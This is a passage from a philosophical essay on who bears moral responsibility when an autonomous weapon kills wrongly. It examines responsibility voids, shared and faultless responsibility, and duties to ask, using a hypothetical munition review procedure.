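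Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation* (2017), call an outcome for which no individual is responsible a responsibility void, and doubt that this kind of case produces one. They hold someone responsible for an outcome if the person was capable of acting as a moral agent, contributed causally to the outcome, and had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing. An act contributes if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. This test is useful when an outcome has more causes than it needed. If two more reviewers had accepted every premise, each premise would have passed by four votes to one, and changing any single vote would not have changed the result. Each yes vote would still count as a cause, because it belongs to a set of three yes votes that was just enough for a majority.

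With only three reviewers, the causal question is easy, because each cast two yes votes and changing either one would have stopped the mission. Braham and van Hees require only that a person could have chosen something that made their own contribution less likely, not that they had full control over the outcome. The engineer could have voted that the area wasn't clear, although she believed it was. Braham and van Hees consider such an insincere vote a reasonable alternative, but Pettit's argument rules it out.

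An insincere vote seems a poor remedy in a weapons review, because a later planner might rely on the false record. But the engineer had honest alternatives. She could have written on the form that she would refuse the mission, or asked for a vote on the mission as a whole. Unless the army forbade both, she and her colleagues had a reasonable way to avoid contributing.

Duijf looks instead at the reasoning behind each vote. When the members of a group reason as a team and misjudge the facts, he assigns most blame to those who held the mistaken beliefs, unless those beliefs were justified. Each reviewer was right about one premise and wrong about two, so two reviewers accepted each false premise. Whether any reviewer is blameworthy depends on their reasons for accepting those premises.

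On Duijf's account, responsibility voids can arise only where people hold justified false beliefs or expectations. They don't arise when people have good reason to pursue their own aims, since there is then no group that deserves blame. If people should have cooperated but pursued their own aims, they are individually at fault.

Some voids come from a failure to coordinate. Braham and van Hees describe two friends who agree to meet but forget to say which of two equally likely places, and they go to different ones. Neither is responsible for the missed meeting, because neither had a choice that made it less likely. Similarly, if an analyst can send a warning on either of two radio channels and the operator can listen to only one, the warning may go unheard without either being at fault. Duijf points out that an agreement or an obvious convention removes this kind of void. In an army, somebody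 should have assigned the channel beforehand, so an investigator who finds a void between two people should ask who organised their work.

Braham and van Hees also prove that unless one person can force any possible outcome, a decision procedure can always lead either to a void, in which no one is responsible, or to fragmented responsibility, in which people are responsible for different features of the outcome. They don't calculate how often either happens. They would rather accept fragmentation than voids, although fragmentation makes it harder to compare what each person owes.

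Responsibility can be split among the three reviewers. The engineer may have to answer for accepting the area and the link but not the sensor, and the analyst for the sensor and the link. An investigator can therefore find all three partly to blame without finding anyone who understood the whole risk, so blame after a strike does not prove that the weapon was under meaningful human control before it.

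These verdicts depend on the criterion for responsibility, and *A Logical Study of Moral Responsibility* (Duijf 2023) distinguishes seven. Suppose a worried tester resigns, knowing that her replacement will be careless. Unless resigning itself counts as a contribution, Braham and van Hees's criterion excuses her, because she has reduced the chance that she will help cause a bad strike. Under another of the seven, people can be responsible if they could have made the harm itself less likely, as she could have by staying. This second criterion suits weapons better, because it doesn't reward people for merely avoiding personal involvement.

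### Sharing responsibility without dividing it

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military chain of command already solves this problem by distributing responsibility among decision-makers at different levels and limiting what each subordinate may do. If an army uses autonomous weapons within this hierarchy, the weapons' creators and the civilian and military superiors can all be responsible for what the weapons do.

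Several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm. If three people push a car over a cliff with someone inside, each is guilty of the whole killing, not a third of it. In the same way, the general who decided that reviewers would vote only on premises and the commander who ordered the launch could each be fully responsible for the technicians' deaths, and blaming one would not clear the other.

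This fits the general better than the commander. The general chose the procedure and could have foreseen its weakness. Rank makes it easy to say who should have known about a problem, but it doesn't show that they could have known. The commander received an approved mission and may have had no sign that all three reviewers objected.

*A Moral Bind?* (2023) objects on practical grounds that commanders' incentives undermine proposals of this kind. For example, a general who would answer for a flawed procedure has little reason to investigate it and may prefer to blame the operator.

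Most of the recent replies nevertheless agree with Schulzke that somebody will usually be responsible:

- *The Soldier's Share* (2023) argues that the ordinary moral understanding of war, including command responsibility, is enough to assign blame for wrongful killing by these weapons. But it expects them to place heavier demands on people's foresight and competence.
- Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, says that in almost all cases one or more people will obviously be responsible for deploying the weapon and for what follows.
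- Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes that there will always be gaps in accountability for targeting mistakes.
- Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, holds that a chain of command is culpable if it authorises a system that it can't reliably understand in the circumstances. He adds that an audit trail can provide the evidence needed to hold a commander to account.

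Wood is right that somebody decides to deploy, but that commander may have relied on a misleading form, in which case responsibility for the decision doesn't settle who deserves blame for the deaths. Filler's argument extends to the people who earlier authorised the munition without understanding it. His audit trail would help only if it preserved the reviewers' individual votes, because a log that recorded "approved" three times would omit the most important evidence.

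Designers raise a separate difficulty. *Mele's Digital Zygote* (2025), which concerns developers of neural networks, describes two radical options: give up on accountability, or hold developers fully responsible for everything their networks do. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022) suggests avoiding this choice by assigning different kinds of accountability to different people. The manufacturer might have to compensate the victims, the commander might lose a promotion, and someone else might be criminally liable. This suits the case of the reviewers, where responsibility is split among many people. But it could also give everyone a mild penalty for a serious wrong, so an army should decide what each person deserves before considering what is convenient.

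### Changes too small to notice

Each reviewer's vote made an obvious difference. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a case in which no single act seems to make a difference. A thousand torturers each used to turn up the pain of one victim in a thousand tiny steps. Now each presses a button that turns up the pain of all thousand victims by one step. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

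The radar munition could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose ten engineers, one after another, lower the matching threshold slightly so that the receiver picks up weaker signals. Each change raises the error rate by one percentage point, and together they raise it from 2% to 12% (invented figures). In a trial of 200 runs, the first change would raise expected errors from 4 to 6, which nobody could tell apart from bad luck. All ten changes would raise them to 24. An engineer can't excuse her change just by showing that it made no measurable difference.

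But Parfit's torturers know what the others are doing, whereas an engineer may never have heard of the earlier changes and may have no reason to suspect them. Parfit's argument rebuts the excuse that one person's share was too small to matter, but not the excuse that the person had no way of knowing about the rest.

Whether one person is to blame for a shared harm may also depend on whether the others were at fault. *Being implicated* (2021) describes a large group of people who pour paint solvent into a lake after a normally reliable source has told them it is harmless. Adam adds some too, knowing it is toxic. The others poured in enough to kill the fish many times over without his. The paper suggests that it is fitting to be indignant at Adam for his recklessness, but not for the fish's death. If everyone had been reckless, he would have shared the blame for the fish's death too.

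By this reasoning, if nine engineers had honestly misunderstood the threshold and the tenth knew the danger, the tenth would be guilty of recklessness but perhaps not of the deaths. That conclusion is hard to accept for the munition, because the tenth engineer could have warned the other nine or the commander. Her silence may well have made a difference even if her own change did not.

### Floridi's responsibility without fault

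Harm can also come from people who, unlike Parfit's torturers, do nothing wrong. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, considers networks of people and machines whose individually neutral actions combine to cause harm. He proposes identifying the harm, tracing everyone who helped cause it, and treating each of them as fully responsible unless there is good reason to excuse them. This doesn't require proof of intention or negligence. The network's members then change how they work, and the process repeats until the results are acceptable.

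He illustrates the proposal with two Dutch rulings. Traffic rules allowed at most two cyclists to ride side by side. In 1948 the Supreme Court held that if a third joined them, all three were fully responsible, because any of them could easily end the violation. A similar rule allowed at most three boats to moor side by side. When a fourth joined them, the court decided in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, because the others could not easily move.

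After the strike on the weather station, everyone from the programmers to the operator would start out fully responsible. The operator should be excused because the jammed link left them unable to intervene, like the boats that couldn't move. The reviewers are more like the cyclists, because each could have stopped the mission by changing their vote.

Floridi admits that responsibility without fault can be unfair. He argues that some of this unfairness is tragic and unavoidable, and that in other cases people can protect themselves if they know the rule in advance. His aim is to prevent harm, not to punish. He also recognises that the rule may make people too cautious, and that protesting is harder for a junior employee than for a successful executive.

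Floridi's rule works well for deciding who must answer an investigator's questions and help repair the system, but it would be a bad basis for punishment. A tester who had warned everyone would have to clear herself with documents that the army holds and might prefer not to release. The rule also doesn't establish whether anyone behaved badly, which the family of a dead technician may want to know more than anything else.

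### When failing to ask is a fault

As with the drunk driver, blame doesn't require control at the moment of the harm. Johannes Himmelreich (2019) explains commanders' responsibility by their control over whether to deploy a weapon that carries a risk of harm. It can likewise be fair to blame a tester or a lawyer who had a reasonable chance to reduce the risk, provided they knew about it or had no good excuse for not knowing.

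Because of that proviso, it matters whether a reviewer should have asked what the others thought. Suppose the three reviewers voted aloud, and the engineer voted that the area was clear after hearing the analyst say it wasn't. Unless she had strong evidence of her own, she was at fault for ignoring the person whose job was to know. If the reviewers instead filled in forms separately, she may not have known that the analyst disagreed. Her mistake is then excusable only if she couldn't reasonably have been expected to ask.

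The duty needs limits. If all six contributors in the munition's inventory had to question one another about every change, each change would require 30 enquiries, and people would soon stop reading the replies. A contributor who doesn't ask is more plausibly at fault when:

- their own decision relies on the answer;
- they have someone to ask and enough time to do it;
- the answer could still change what they or someone else does.

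The legal reviewer who never learned that the trials took place only in the desert meets all three conditions, since one telephone call would have revealed it. The reviewer's share in the strike was small, but failing to make the call could be a serious fault. An operator with a minute to launch and nobody to consult is not at fault for failing to ask. The duty can also fall on the person who has the information. A tester who knows that the reviewer's summary leaves out the trial site should say so without being asked.

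Duijf suggests that the possibility of voids may be a reason to require better justification for people's beliefs. A duty to ask would require this, so it should make voids rarer, but it can't eliminate them. The engineer may ask, and the analyst may check recent pictures carefully and answer honestly, but the answer may still be wrong. If the army had also organised the work as well as anyone could expect, the deaths would be a terrible accident for which no one was to blame.

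If the army could have organised the work better, Thompson would look at who designed the procedure or failed to correct it. He expects this search to lead to many people again, since organisations are shaped by many people's decisions over many years, and some of those people will have left. He therefore wants organisations to appoint overseers in advance and hold them accountable for finding and correcting defects in the structure. For the munition, an overseer could be an officer whose job includes noticing that the form has no question about the whole mission. If she didn't notice, or noticed and did nothing, investigators would know whom to question first.

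Thompson wants overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, and he admits that these requirements conflict. An officer from outside the programme might never hear the engineers' private doubts. One who had worked with them for years probably would, but she might hesitate to report her friends.
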